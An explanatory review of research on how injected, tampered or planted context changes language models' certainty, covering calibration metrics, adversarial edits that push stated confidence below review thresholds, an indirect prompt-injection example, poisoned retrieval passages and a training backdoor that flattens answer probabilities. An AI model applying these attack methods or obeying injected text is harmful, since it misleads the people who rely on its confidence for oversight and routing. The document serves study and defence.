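# Manipulating an AI system's certainty through injected or tampered context

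## What a model's certainty is and which text can move it

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write one short piece of text (a token) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program can estimate how certain the model is from those probabilities or from what the model writes about its own answer. Many systems use this estimate to accept confident answers and pass doubtful ones to a person or a stronger model. The estimate depends on the model's context, which is all the text it reads before producing the next token, including instructions, user messages, documents, tool results, memory entries and its own earlier output. Other people can often write part of that text, and what they write can raise or lower the model's certainty, deliberately or by accident.

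In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, a study of low confidence as a sign of tampering, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-6-luna to sort a sports article by topic. This OpenAI model picks from a fixed list of answers, here World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, and returns a probability for each. It chose Sports with a probability of 1.00. The researchers then left the article unchanged but appended a false note that editors had filed it under world news. This time the model chose World at 0.80, with the other 0.20 on Sports.

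### Four ways to read certainty

The simplest way to measure a model's certainty is to ask for it. The model writes a number ("85%") or a hedge ("probably"), and either one counts as stated confidence. This works on any model because it needs only the text of the reply. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) describes one version, which shows the model a text and a candidate label, asks repeatedly for a number from 0 to 100, and averages the answers. The numbers are not very good, though. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that models tend to give high, rounded scores. It also notes that a model produces its confidence report much as it produces any other text, so the report may match accuracy on average and still reveal little about a particular answer.

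It is also unclear what probability a hedging phrase like "fairly certain" stands for. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, gave each phrase a value equal to the share of correct answers among those that contained it. Across seven models and seven question sets, the average gap between a phrase's value and the accuracy on new questions was about 8 percentage points within one question set and about 18 when they applied the values to another. Numbers that the models stated directly were off by about 17. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, ran a similar test on thirteen newer models, but compared each phrase with how consistently the model repeated the claim. Moving to a different task increased the error on every model, from 0.11 to 0.26 on GPT-5 and from 0.08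 to 0.12 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models kept their phrases in a fairly stable order of strength, but much of that order came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. So if inserted text turns a model's "certainly" into "probably", the model's certainty has likely changed, but the words are a poor measure of how much.

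Token-probability confidence is read from the model's output probabilities rather than from what the model says about its own certainty. For a multiple-choice question, a program reads the probability that the model assigns to each option letter. The model computes these probabilities anyway, but the provider has to release them, and many providers of proprietary models do not. Others release only some of them. Two of the five systems that Yao and colleagues tested return only their five most probable first tokens, so the researchers had to reconstruct the rest. OpenAI now sells access to this kind of probability through its Decisions API, which became generally available in October 2026. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) recommends it for classifying inputs, routing requests and choosing an agent's next action. When the programmer Simon Willison gave it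 a photograph of two pelicans and asked whether the image contained any mammals, it returned a probability of 0.0 with no explanation (Willison, 2026, *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*).

Even this reading depends on how the question is asked. When gpt-6-luna chose among four topics for the tampered sports article, it gave World a probability of 0.80. When Yao and colleagues asked it whether the same article was about world news, yes or no, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.99.

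The remaining method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and count how often the answers agree. Answers agree if they mean the same thing, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. This method requires access only to the replies, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that agreement can be a better indicator of error than token probabilities.

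Researchers who can access a model's internal states have more ways to estimate its certainty, such as training a small classifier on those states to predict mistakes. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 confidence methods, of which 11 can run on the output text alone and 16 need access to the model's internal states.

All four methods measure the model's certainty with the context in place. A planted note is therefore present when the model states a number, when it assigns probabilities, and in each of the ten repeated runs. The ten answers may match because the model read the same misleading sentence in every run.

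### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

A confidence estimate has good calibration when it agrees with accuracy: of the answers a model gives at 80%, about 80% are correct. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

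ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence, of which six are correct, and ten more at 60%, of which six are also correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30 in the first group and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0 = 0.15. If someone inserts text that raises the model's confidence in the second ten answers to 90% and changes nothing else, all twenty answers fall into one group at 90%. Twelve of them are correct, so the ECE doubles to 0.30. Accuracy is 60% in both cases, so an evaluation that recorded only accuracy would not show the change.

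ECE has known weaknesses. A model that gave all twenty answers at 60% confidence would score a perfect zero, even though its confidence wouldn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. ECE also depends on how many groups the analyst makes and where the boundaries fall, and Lin and colleagues note that these choices can change which method scores best.

AUROC measures the other quality, the ability to tell cases apart. It is the chance that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of another, with ties counting as one half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers is 0.5 before the insertion, because both confidence levels have the same mix of right and wrong answers, and still 0.5 afterwards, because all the answers have the same confidence. AUROC therefore does not detect this attack, but the Brier score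 does, rising from 0.285 to 0.33. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well low confidence separates tampered inputs from clean ones. The sports article is a success by that standard, since confidence was 0.80 on the tampered version and 1.00 on the clean one. Whether that difference would trigger an alarm in a working system depends on where the operator sets the cut-off.

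### Who can write to a context

A chat window shows each speaker's turns separately, but the model receives one continuous string in which tags mark the text from the provider, the developer, the user, the tools and the model itself. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models recognise these roles by writing style rather than by the tags. If that holds for notes like the one about the editors, official-sounding prose gives a note some of the influence it would have if it came from a real authority.

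| Part of the context | Usual author | Who else can get text into it |
|---|---|---|
| System messages | The company that provides the model | In OpenAI's scheme, no one |
| Developer instructions | The application developer | Anyone whose text the application copies into them |
| User messages | The user | Authors of whatever the user pastes in; the application, when it sends data this way |
| Retrieved documents | The document owner | Anyone who can edit or add to the collection |
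| Web pages | The website author | Commenters, advertisers, intruders |
| Tool results | The tool provider | Authors of the data that the tool passes on |
| The model's earlier answers and reasoning | The model | The developer, through prefill: text inserted as if the model had written it |
| Agent memory, which an AI agent stores in one session and reads back in later ones | The agent | Anyone whose text the agent saved, or who can edit the store |

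Retrieved documents reach the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step adds documents to the context before the model answers.

The tags record the channel through which text arrived, which may not show who wrote it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, uses the user role for input from end users and as a catch-all for data. A "user message" can therefore consist of a news article to be labeled, with nothing written by the user. Developers may also send "assistant" messages that the model never generated.

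The same document ranks sources by their authority to give instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's, then the user's. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have none, unless someone higher up grants it. (OpenAI has revised the document since then, including in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 revision with an earlier version and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.)

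Prompt injection occurs when someone without authority to instruct a model places text in its input and the model acts on it. When the text is inside a document or web page, this is usually called indirect prompt injection. In one *Model Spec* example, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article's last line asks the assistant to search the user's email for private data and forward it to a stranger. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, point out the odd request and send nothing unless the user asks for it again. In another example, the user authorizes the assistant to follow the instructions on a company wiki page, but an intruder has since altered the page.

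The editors' note changes the model's label through a false claim, whereas both of those attacks use instructions. A rule against obeying untrusted text does not determine how much a model should believe that text. An outdated page or a careless summary can also mislead a model and shift its confidence, even without an attacker.

### What inserted text can do to an answer

Inserted text may or may not change the model's answer, and in either case confidence can rise, fall or stay the same. When the answer changes, we compare the model's confidence in its old answer with its confidence in the new one. In the opening case, confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.80, even though the probability of the new answer, World, rose from nearly zero.

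| | Confidence rises | Confidence falls | Confidence stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | A wrong answer looks safer than the right one did. On open-bosun, a model that Yao and colleagues attacked with text chosen to maximise confidence, the median went from 0.91 on clean articles to 0.98 on successfully attacked ones | Sports at 1.00 becomes World at 0.80 | Sports at 0.95 becomes World at 0.95; confidence gives no hint of the change |
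| Answer stays the same | Ten answers go from 60% to 90%; doubtful answers pass as reliable | A correct answer at 95% drops to 55%, and a system may withhold it or send it to a person | No visible effect |

An attack that changes the model's answer to the one the attacker chose is a hijack and belongs in the top row of the table. A study that records only answers can place an attack in a row but not in a column. It will also miss attacks in the first two cells of the bottom row, which shift a model's confidence without changing its label. Yao and colleagues cite several earlier attacks of this kind.

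A model's confidence should change with the evidence, and a shift is a fault only when the evidence does not warrant it. Lin and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that comes from noise or ambiguity in a task from uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, which more data can reduce. A model asked to name the winner of last night's match should be unsure until it reads a report of the game and close to certain afterwards. If a second report names the other team, its confidence should drop again.

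By Bayes' rule, the odds of a claim after new evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The model gave the sports article a probability of 1.00 for Sports, to two decimals, which leaves at most 0.005 for World, or odds of about 1 to 199 for World against Sports. After the note, the odds were 4 to 1 in favour of World. If these odds are read as beliefs, they rose by a factor of roughly 800 or more, as if such a note were 800 times likelier to appear on a world-news article than on a sports article. Anyone able to edit the text could attach the note to either kind, so the right factor is close to 1. In the experiment the note always named a wrong topic, which if anything made it evidence against World. A large factor might have been reasonable if the newspaper's own software had written the same words into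 a field closed to outsiders. The right factor therefore depends as much on who could have written the text as on what it says, and the wording alone does not show who could have written it.

For the same reason, a better calibration score does not show that a change in certainty was warranted. In the twenty-answer example, a false statement that lowered the model's certainty in the first ten answers from 90% to 60% would reduce the ECE to zero. The model would be better calibrated by luck, and just as easy to push the other way. To tell whether a change was warranted, an experimenter needs to know how strong the inserted text was as evidence, which is easiest when the text is a claim known to be false or a sentence irrelevant to the question.

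## How the wording of a prompt changes confidence

Experiments from 2026 suggest that a model's stated confidence, such as "85%", is largely separate from the token probabilities behind its answer. Text that disturbs one may therefore leave the other unchanged.

### How a model arrives at a rating

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answer trivia questions. They then showed it each question with its answer and asked for a confidence category, with no reasoning before the rating. A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal activity at any token depends only on the text up to that point. The researchers focused on the line break directly after the answer, where the model has processed its answer but not yet the request for a rating. Any sign of a rating there must have formed without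 a request.

They found such a sign. When they added a pattern typical of high confidence to the activity at the line break, the later rating rose, and a low-confidence pattern lowered it. The same change one token later had no effect. When they copied the activity at the line break from a question the model was unsure about into one it was confident about, the rating fell, even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two questions the model was confident about did not lower the rating in this way.

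The model produces the rating at the final position of the prompt. With a short version of the prompt, the researchers cut that position off from the question and answer, and the rating changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control test. Cutting it off from the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases. The model therefore seems to retrieve an evaluation it has already formed and to do little new checking when asked for the rating.

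Six measures based on token probabilities accounted for only 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while activity at the line break accounted for 38%. The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering. In Magistral, the information was also spread across the reasoning, so disrupting the line break alone had no clear effect. All three models are open and modest in size. Kumaran and colleagues regard retrieval as the main way the models produce a rating, but allow for others.

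If larger models work the same way, text inserted before the answer can influence the evaluation as it forms. Text inserted after the answer would come too late for that and could only affect how the model retrieves or reports the result.

Ratings can also be too high for reasons that have little to do with the answer. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) studied two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered factual questions and then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. Wherever a model was wrong, the researchers swapped in the correct answer and changed nothing else. In some cases the model's confidence dropped sharply, when ideally it would have risen. The researchers used those cases to look for the parts of the network that push ratings up. They measured this effect as the gap between the model's scores for high numbers such as 90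 and its scores for low numbers such as 10.

Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of that gap. The components involved were mostly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same for all three sets of questions. A check on Qwen2.5-7B pointed to the same region. Adjusting ten components while the model produced its rating reduced the ECE on one question set from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama.

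The Llama figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The setting that gave an ECE of 0.02 had a Brier score of 0.161, while a slightly weaker adjustment gave a worse ECE (0.06) but a better Brier score (0.146). This would be consistent with the stronger correction pushing most ratings towards one low value, which can produce a low ECE.

### Harmless rewording

If part of the network pushes ratings up almost regardless of the answer, small changes in wording should not move them much. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested this on 11 models, including GPT-4o and others with 7 to 123 billion parameters. They phrased the instruction to answer in ten equivalent ways, kept the question fixed, and computed

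robustness = 1 − average standard deviation of confidence across the ten wordings

The comparison included only wordings that produced equivalent answers. Stated confidence scored 0.99 for consistency across them on a set of science questions and 0.98 on PopQA, a set of factual questions, which means it typically varied by one or two percentage points. The probability of the answer text, a form of token-probability confidence, varied by five or six points.

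Stated confidence also hardly moved when the model's answer changed, which makes its steadiness across wordings less reassuring. A score that stays high whatever the model answers will also stay high when the prompt is reworded. The researchers drew ten answers to each question and measured how much more confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. For stated confidence, the difference was 0.03 on the science questions and 0.07 on PopQA, compared with 0.17 and 0.20 for the probability of the answer text. Stated confidence also had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.61 on PopQA.

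Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, found similar behaviour when the text being judged changed. On film reviews that other researchers had edited to cause misclassification, average stated confidence fell by at most 5 points, even though the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, dropped from 100% to about 86%. In another test, they deleted a question's words one at a time, starting with the most important. The answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its starting level even with most of the question gone.

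Changing the form of the request had a much larger effect. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several steps of inference, Llama-3-8B gave an average confidence of 43% when it answered directly and 92% when the prompt told it to think step by step first. GPT-3.5 stayed at about 95% either way. When the prompt offered a choice of seven phrases, from "completely certain" to "very uncertain", instead of asking for a number, GPT-3.5's average on one question set fell from about 95% to 85%. Some of that fall may come from the scale used to turn the phrases into numbers. Still, an operator who sets a confidence threshold with one form of request can't assume the threshold will work with another.

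### Words of certainty in the prompt

In 2023 Kaitlyn Zhou, Dan Jurafsky and Tatsunori Hashimoto reported that models answered less accurately, on average, when a prompt expressed certainty than when it expressed doubt. Obadinma and Zhu later measured how such phrases affect the confidence a model states in its own answer, by adding a short sentence in which the speaker claims a given level of confidence. The table gives the average stated confidence when the models answered without reasoning first. With no added sentence, it was about 87% for Llama-3-8B and 95% for GPT-3.5.

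| Confidence claimed in the added sentence | Llama-3-8B, sentence in the question | GPT-3.5, sentence in the question | Llama-3-8B, sentence in the system prompt | GPT-3.5, sentence in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 69% | 73% | 95% |
| 25% | 33% | 32% | 62% | 92% |
| 50% | 52% | 53% | 73% | 91% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 83% | 90% |
| 100% | 98% | 100% | 90% | 97% |

Claims of 50% and 75% in the question moved both models' confidence almost exactly to the claimed number. The same sentences had much less effect in the system prompt, particularly on GPT-3.5, even though the system prompt holds the developer's instructions and might be expected to have more influence. Reasoning before answering gave some protection. The 0% claim then left both models' average confidence within two points of normal, but the 75% claim still lowered GPT-3.5's to 80%.

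The researchers added twelve phrases to questions, including direct requests for high or low ratings, and these affected the answers as well. GPT-3.5 changed 9% of its originally correct answers and 32% of its incorrect ones. Some of the incorrect ones may have become correct, so the net effect on accuracy is unclear. Anyone reading the prompt would notice these attempts to set the rating. Claims of certainty can also help a wrong answer pass a review threshold.

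### Searching for the lowest rating

The main attacks in the study are harder to notice. Obadinma and Zhu give the example of a lawyer who uses a model to screen past cases and reads only those it rates as relevant with high confidence. An opponent who can edit the case database could alter an important case so that the model's confidence falls below the cut-off and the lawyer never sees the case.

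The attacker's goal, in their formulation, is to find the edited text x′ that gives the lowest stated confidence C while staying close in meaning to the original text x:

minimise C(x′), subject to similarity(x, x′) > 0.8

A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity score measures how close the two lists are. The attacker doesn't need access to the target model's probabilities or internal states, because the confidence rating in each reply shows whether an edit helped. The edits can go into the question, the system prompt that explains how to answer and rate confidence, or a worked example in the prompt.

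In one type of attack, the attacker makes small changes to existing text, such as synonyms or typing errors, and keeps those that lower the confidence rating. The other type adds a phrase to the system prompt. To find the phrase, a program tries many candidates on practice questions and repeatedly recombines the ones that lower confidence most. This takes many queries, but the attacker can then reuse the phrase with questions not used in the search. Depending on the version of the attack, the result is a string of words or fluent sentences.

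Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with a smaller set on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. The questions came from StrategyQA, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedMCQA (medical entrance exams). The researchers tested 200 questions for each combination and obtained the confidence rating in four ways, including by asking for step-by-step reasoning and by averaging over several answers.

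The study's headline figure, a drop in average confidence of up to 30%, comes from a single combination, in which an added string of words lowered Llama-3-8B's average by 29.5 points. Over all combinations, the same method lowered confidence by 10.3 points on Llama-3-8B and 1.6 on GPT-3.5. Randomly chosen words about confidence, used as a control, lowered it by less than one point on both models. The fluent sentences had a smaller effect than the word strings on Llama-3-8B (3.4 points) but a larger one on GPT-3.5 (6.7 points).

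Small edits to the question also had modest average effects. The more effective of two word-level methods replaced, swapped or deleted words and lowered confidence by 7.6 points on average. It failed on more than half of the questions, but where it worked, confidence fell by about 18 points, for example from 90% to 72%, which is enough to cross many thresholds. In a narrower set of tests, applying the same edits to the system prompt lowered average confidence by 11.2 points. On Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, edits to the question lowered confidence by 4 to 7 points.

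The word edits also changed many of the answers themselves, including 42% of those that were originally correct and 74% of those that were incorrect. On GPT-4o, two methods changed 13% and 25% of the correct answers. The highest rate in the study was 100%, when typing errors changed every correct answer from Llama-3-8B with step-by-step reasoning on TruthfulQA. However, the published percentages for that case are consistent with only 7 correct answers out of 200. Guessing among four options would give about 50, so the program that extracted the model's answers may have made errors.

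The search also stopped as soon as an answer changed, so its results mix changed answers with lower confidence. In a separate test, the researchers rejected any edit that changed the answer. Average confidence still fell by 9.2 points on Llama-3-8B and 5.0 on GPT-3.5.

A comparison with token probabilities is consistent with the idea that stated confidence comes from a separate evaluation. On StrategyQA, word edits cut Llama-3-8B's stated confidence from 43% to 22%, while its token-probability confidence stayed at about 92%. A system that read only the probabilities would have missed this drop. In most tests, the two measures had little correlation even before the attack.

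Lower confidence sometimes came with worse calibration and sometimes with better. On GPT-4o, the expected calibration error (ECE) usually rose, in one case from 0.10 to 0.23. On Llama-3-70B it sometimes fell, in one case from 0.30 to 0.19, probably because the model had been overconfident.

These models are all old (Llama 3 and GPT-4o date from 2024, and GPT-3.5 is older), so the effects may differ in size in current systems. Yao and colleagues gave gpt-6-luna a false editors' note in 2026 and showed that one added sentence can still shift a newer model, but they measured token probabilities and used a false claim rather than a change in wording.

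### Defences against these attacks

Obadinma and Zhu tested four defences against the fluent added sentences, because those are the hardest to filter. Other researchers had developed the defences mainly against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The results below are for Llama-3-8B, over three question sets and three ways of asking for a rating.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
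|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | A second model rewrites the prompt | It changed the rating on 34% to 92% of clean prompts. Attacked prompts ended up as much as 34.5 points below the original average |
| SmoothLLM | The system makes several copies with random character changes and combines the answers | It changed the rating on 72% to 100% of clean prompts. Attacked prompts ended up between 10 points below and 7 points above the original average |
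| Perplexity filter | The system rejects text that a language model finds improbable | It caught between 0% and 75% of successful attacks and rejected no clean prompts |
| LLM-Guard | A detector rejects gibberish | It caught no attacks in five of nine settings and all of them in one. It rejected up to 12% of clean prompts |

Paraphrasing did more damage than the attack, whose fluent sentences never lowered Llama-3-8B's average by more than 13.6 points when no defence was used. Rewriting a prompt can be a sensible defence against harmful replies, because a slight change to a harmless reply matters little. But when a system depends on the rating, a defence that changes most ratings on clean prompts causes the same problem as the attack.

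The two filters avoid that difficulty, but they screen for strange text, and the attacker's sentences were fairly ordinary. The perplexity filter caught 75% of the attacks on one combination and fewer than half on each of the other eight, even though the researchers favoured it by choosing its cut-off separately for each combination so that no clean prompt would fail.

Changing how the model reported its confidence did not help much either. Attacks lowered ratings by similar amounts whether the model chose a phrase or a number, and having it rate its answer in a separate step helped little. Asking for a confidence level at each step of the reasoning produced lower and less inflated ratings, but attacks could lower those ratings more easily.

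### Backdoors put in by training

An attacker who can train the model has much finer control. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Uncertainty is Fragile* with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and displays only when its input contains a particular trigger. The backdoor made the model look unsure without changing its preferred answer.

Suppose a model gives the correct option in a six-option question a probability of 0.95 and each of the others 0.01. With the trigger present, the correct option might drop to 0.20 and the others rise to 0.16 each. The model still picks the same answer, but its probabilities now say almost nothing. One way to measure the difference is entropy:

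H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each option, and a higher H means more uncertainty. In this example H rises from 0.28 to 1.79 (with natural logarithms), which is practically the maximum for six options.

Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned four models, Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of them with a trigger. The training objective had two parts:

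loss = λ × (distance from equal probabilities when the trigger is present) + (penalty for changing the answer)

The weight λ sets the balance between them. The triggers tested were a short string of text, a small change in how the prompt asks for the answer, and a rewrite of the prompt in Shakespearean style.

With the short string, the attack succeeded on 100% of test questions for three models and on 97.2% for Yi-34B. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised uncertainty by any amount, so these rates don't measure the size of the change. The backdoor also worked on biomedical questions unlike those in training, although the success rate for Mistral-7B fell to 57.2%.

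This attack requires access to training because the trigger string causes uncertainty only in a model whose weights, the numbers it learns, have been altered to respond to it. An attacker would have to distribute a modified model or gain access to someone else's fine-tuning process. Training also lets the attacker adjust the weights until the trigger flattens the model's probabilities without changing its answer.

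Ordinary injection works on an unaltered model. The attacker needs only a way to write into the context, but has to find text that the model already responds to and has less control over the effect. This limited control helps explain why the edits in Obadinma and Zhu's main experiments changed so many answers while lowering confidence.

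## Retrieved documents that mislead, contradict or distract

Most of the bad pages that a model retrieves through search are simply off topic, out of date or wrong, but attackers planted others.

### How a document reaches the model

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) starts with a collection of documents, such as a company wiki or the web, which software splits into passages and indexes. When a question arrives, a search program called a retriever scores the passages by how well they match it. BM25, a common retriever, looks for words that the question and passage share and gives rare words more weight. Another, Contriever, uses a neural network to compare meanings. The system copies the few highest-scoring passages into the context beside the question, and the model answers.

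A false document enters before retrieval, when someone adds a page to the collection or edits one. The retriever does not filter it out, because it measures how well a passage matches the question, and a page with the wrong answer can match as well as a page with the right one. Useless documents enter during retrieval, because a system set to fetch three passages will fetch three even if the collection has nothing on the subject. Retrieved pages also commonly contradict each other; *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that this happens for 25% of ordinary factual questions, even when the question is unambiguous.

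Many chatbots now write their own search queries, which adds another source of error. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) had two annotators sort the failed searches of four commercial models by cause. Misuse of good evidence accounted for at most 17% of each model's failures, and poor queries and poor sources accounted for the rest.

Planted documents differ from accidentally wrong ones mainly in the other pages retrieved with them. Pages that are wrong by accident tend to contain different errors, and a correct page often appears alongside them. An attacker can write several pages that agree with each other, or target a question that few other pages answer. If an AI agent saves a planted page to its memory, the false claim can also remain there after the question is answered.

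### A correct passage among bad ones

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured how bad passages affect stated confidence. They distinguished four kinds:

- a gold passage supports the correct answer;
- a counterfactual passage supports a wrong answer;
- a relevant passage is on the topic but does not contain the answer;
- an irrelevant passage has nothing to do with the question.

The first experiment used ordinary retrieval from Wikipedia, with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of factual questions. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and the retriever. This is very poor calibration, but the result doesn't show the cause, since the retriever may have missed the right page or returned a misleading one.

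For a controlled test, they skipped the retriever and gave the model either the gold passage alone or the gold passage with two bad passages of the same kind. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the bad passages. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B and for a DeepSeek model of the same size that reasons before answering, averaged over the four question sets and three positions of the gold passage.

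| Passages in the context | Llama: ECE | Llama: AUROC | DeepSeek: ECE | DeepSeek: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Gold and two relevant | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Gold and two irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Gold and two counterfactual | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Counterfactual passages did by far the most damage. Average confidence stayed close to what it was with the gold passage alone, so most of the increase in ECE must come from answers that became wrong. AUROC was about 0.5, so withholding the least confident answers would have worked about as well as withholding answers at random.

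The results were worse still on StrategyQA, where every answer is either true or false, so two counterfactual passages always support the same wrong answer. Llama's AUROC was between 0.29 and 0.40, which means it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Across the four question sets, Llama's ECE was higher when the gold passage came first (0.53) than when it came last (0.45).

Relevant and irrelevant passages affected calibration less, but they raised average confidence on the two question sets for which Liu and colleagues plotted it. The researchers suggest that the models became more certain simply because they had more text. They give no numbers for the rise, but the ECE results suggest that it was modest.

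An irrelevant passage is not evidence for or against an answer, so it should not change a model's confidence. Two passages that contradict a third should lower confidence, at least if the model has no other way to tell which is right. On average, these models' confidence changed when they were given irrelevant passages but not when they were given contradictory ones.

### When no passage helps

In other experiments, by contrast, unhelpful documents seem to make models less sure. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, gave small Llama and Qwen models ten documents at a time. When none of the ten contained the answer, Qwen-2.5-7B declined to answer 36% of questions, compared with 3% when it had no documents. It declined about the same share of the questions it could answer without documents. With one helpful document among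 the ten, it declined none.

They also measured confidence by asking each question 16 times and counting how often the answers agreed. With ten unhelpful documents, these confidence scores spread over a wider range. The table gives Llama's Brier scores on an English question set (lower is better). The ranges cover four ways of asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

| Measure of confidence | No documents | Ten unhelpful | One helpful, nine unhelpful |
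|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among answers | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Stated confidence | 0.23–0.45 | 0.14–0.19 | 0.18–0.21 |

Unhelpful documents made the agreement score worse and the stated score better on the same model and question set. The scores leave out questions the model declined, so the columns don't cover exactly the same questions. Even so, a researcher who used only one of these measures could have drawn the opposite conclusion by using the other.

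Most of the apparent disagreement with NOVA comes from the different baselines. Liu and colleagues started from a context that already contained the answer, so adding bad passages could only make it worse. Zhou and colleagues started with no documents, so adding one helpful document among nine unhelpful ones was a large improvement. Where the two designs overlap, the results are fairly consistent. With irrelevant passages and no gold passage, the AUROC of Llama's stated confidence in the NOVA tests was 0.74, a little higher than with the gold passage alone, so its confidence still partly distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

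The choice of model also matters. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave nine models multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams and measured their confidence from token probabilities. The table compares results with no documents and with three irrelevant ones placed before the question. Average confidence is calculated from the probabilities the study reports for right and wrong answers. The calibration error is a variant of ECE that puts equal numbers of answers in each group.

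| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 57% → 85% | 52% → 52% | 0.06 → 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63% → 66% | 60% → 46% | 0.04 → 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% → 59% | 49% → 47% | 0.12 → 0.12 |
| Llama 2 70B | 40% → 39% | 38% → 32% | 0.02 → 0.07 |

When Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, was given three documents about other questions, its confidence rose by 28 points with no change in accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B became less accurate but stayed as confident, while the smaller Qwen model changed little on either measure. Ozaki and colleagues concluded that irrelevant documents rarely raise confidence, which is fair for most of their models, but Phi-3.5 is a large exception.

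Some of the variation may have little to do with how well models judge documents. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 59% to 21% whether the documents were irrelevant or contained the answer, so the longer prompt itself probably caused the drop.

### Training a model to discount bad passages

Liu and colleagues drew up three rules for how a model should treat retrieved passages. Write f(q, P) for the answer and confidence that a model gives to question q with passages P:

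1. Conflict independence: if some passages support a wrong answer, the model should answer as if it had none, so f(q, P) ≈ f(q, no passages). The model can't see which passage is wrong, so in practice this applies when passages contradict each other.
2. Noise invariance: irrelevant passages should make no difference, so f(q, P) ≈ f(q, P without the irrelevant ones).
3. Parametric fallback: if no passage helps, the model should again answer from what it learned in training.

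They then trained each of the four models on its own best answers. The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from more than one source, and each came with three passages. Some sets of passages contained a contradiction, some mixed the gold passage with useless ones, and some had no gold passage. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. In each, it judged every passage, judged whether the passages agreed on an answer, applied the rules, and gave an answer with a confidence rating.

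A program discarded responses that misjudged the passages or showed no sign of the rules. For each question, it then kept the remaining response whose confidence best matched the outcome, high for a correct answer and low for a wrong one. Balancing the three types of passage set left 1,945 of the original 96,000 responses per model, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on those.

One example question was about the home planet of Maggie's father in *The Simpsons*, and three passages gave three different planets. The original Llama answered with a wrong planet at 80% confidence. The trained version's response mentioned the contradiction and gave its answer 10% confidence.

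Averaged over all four models and question sets, training reduced ECE from 0.41 to 0.30 and raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.73. Training also reduced ECE from 0.28 to 0.20 in a test with five passages instead of three. With real passages that Contriever retrieved from Wikipedia, it reduced ECE from 0.49 to 0.30, so the benefit extended beyond passages that Gemini wrote. Accuracy rose by one or two points on three models and fell by about five on Llama.

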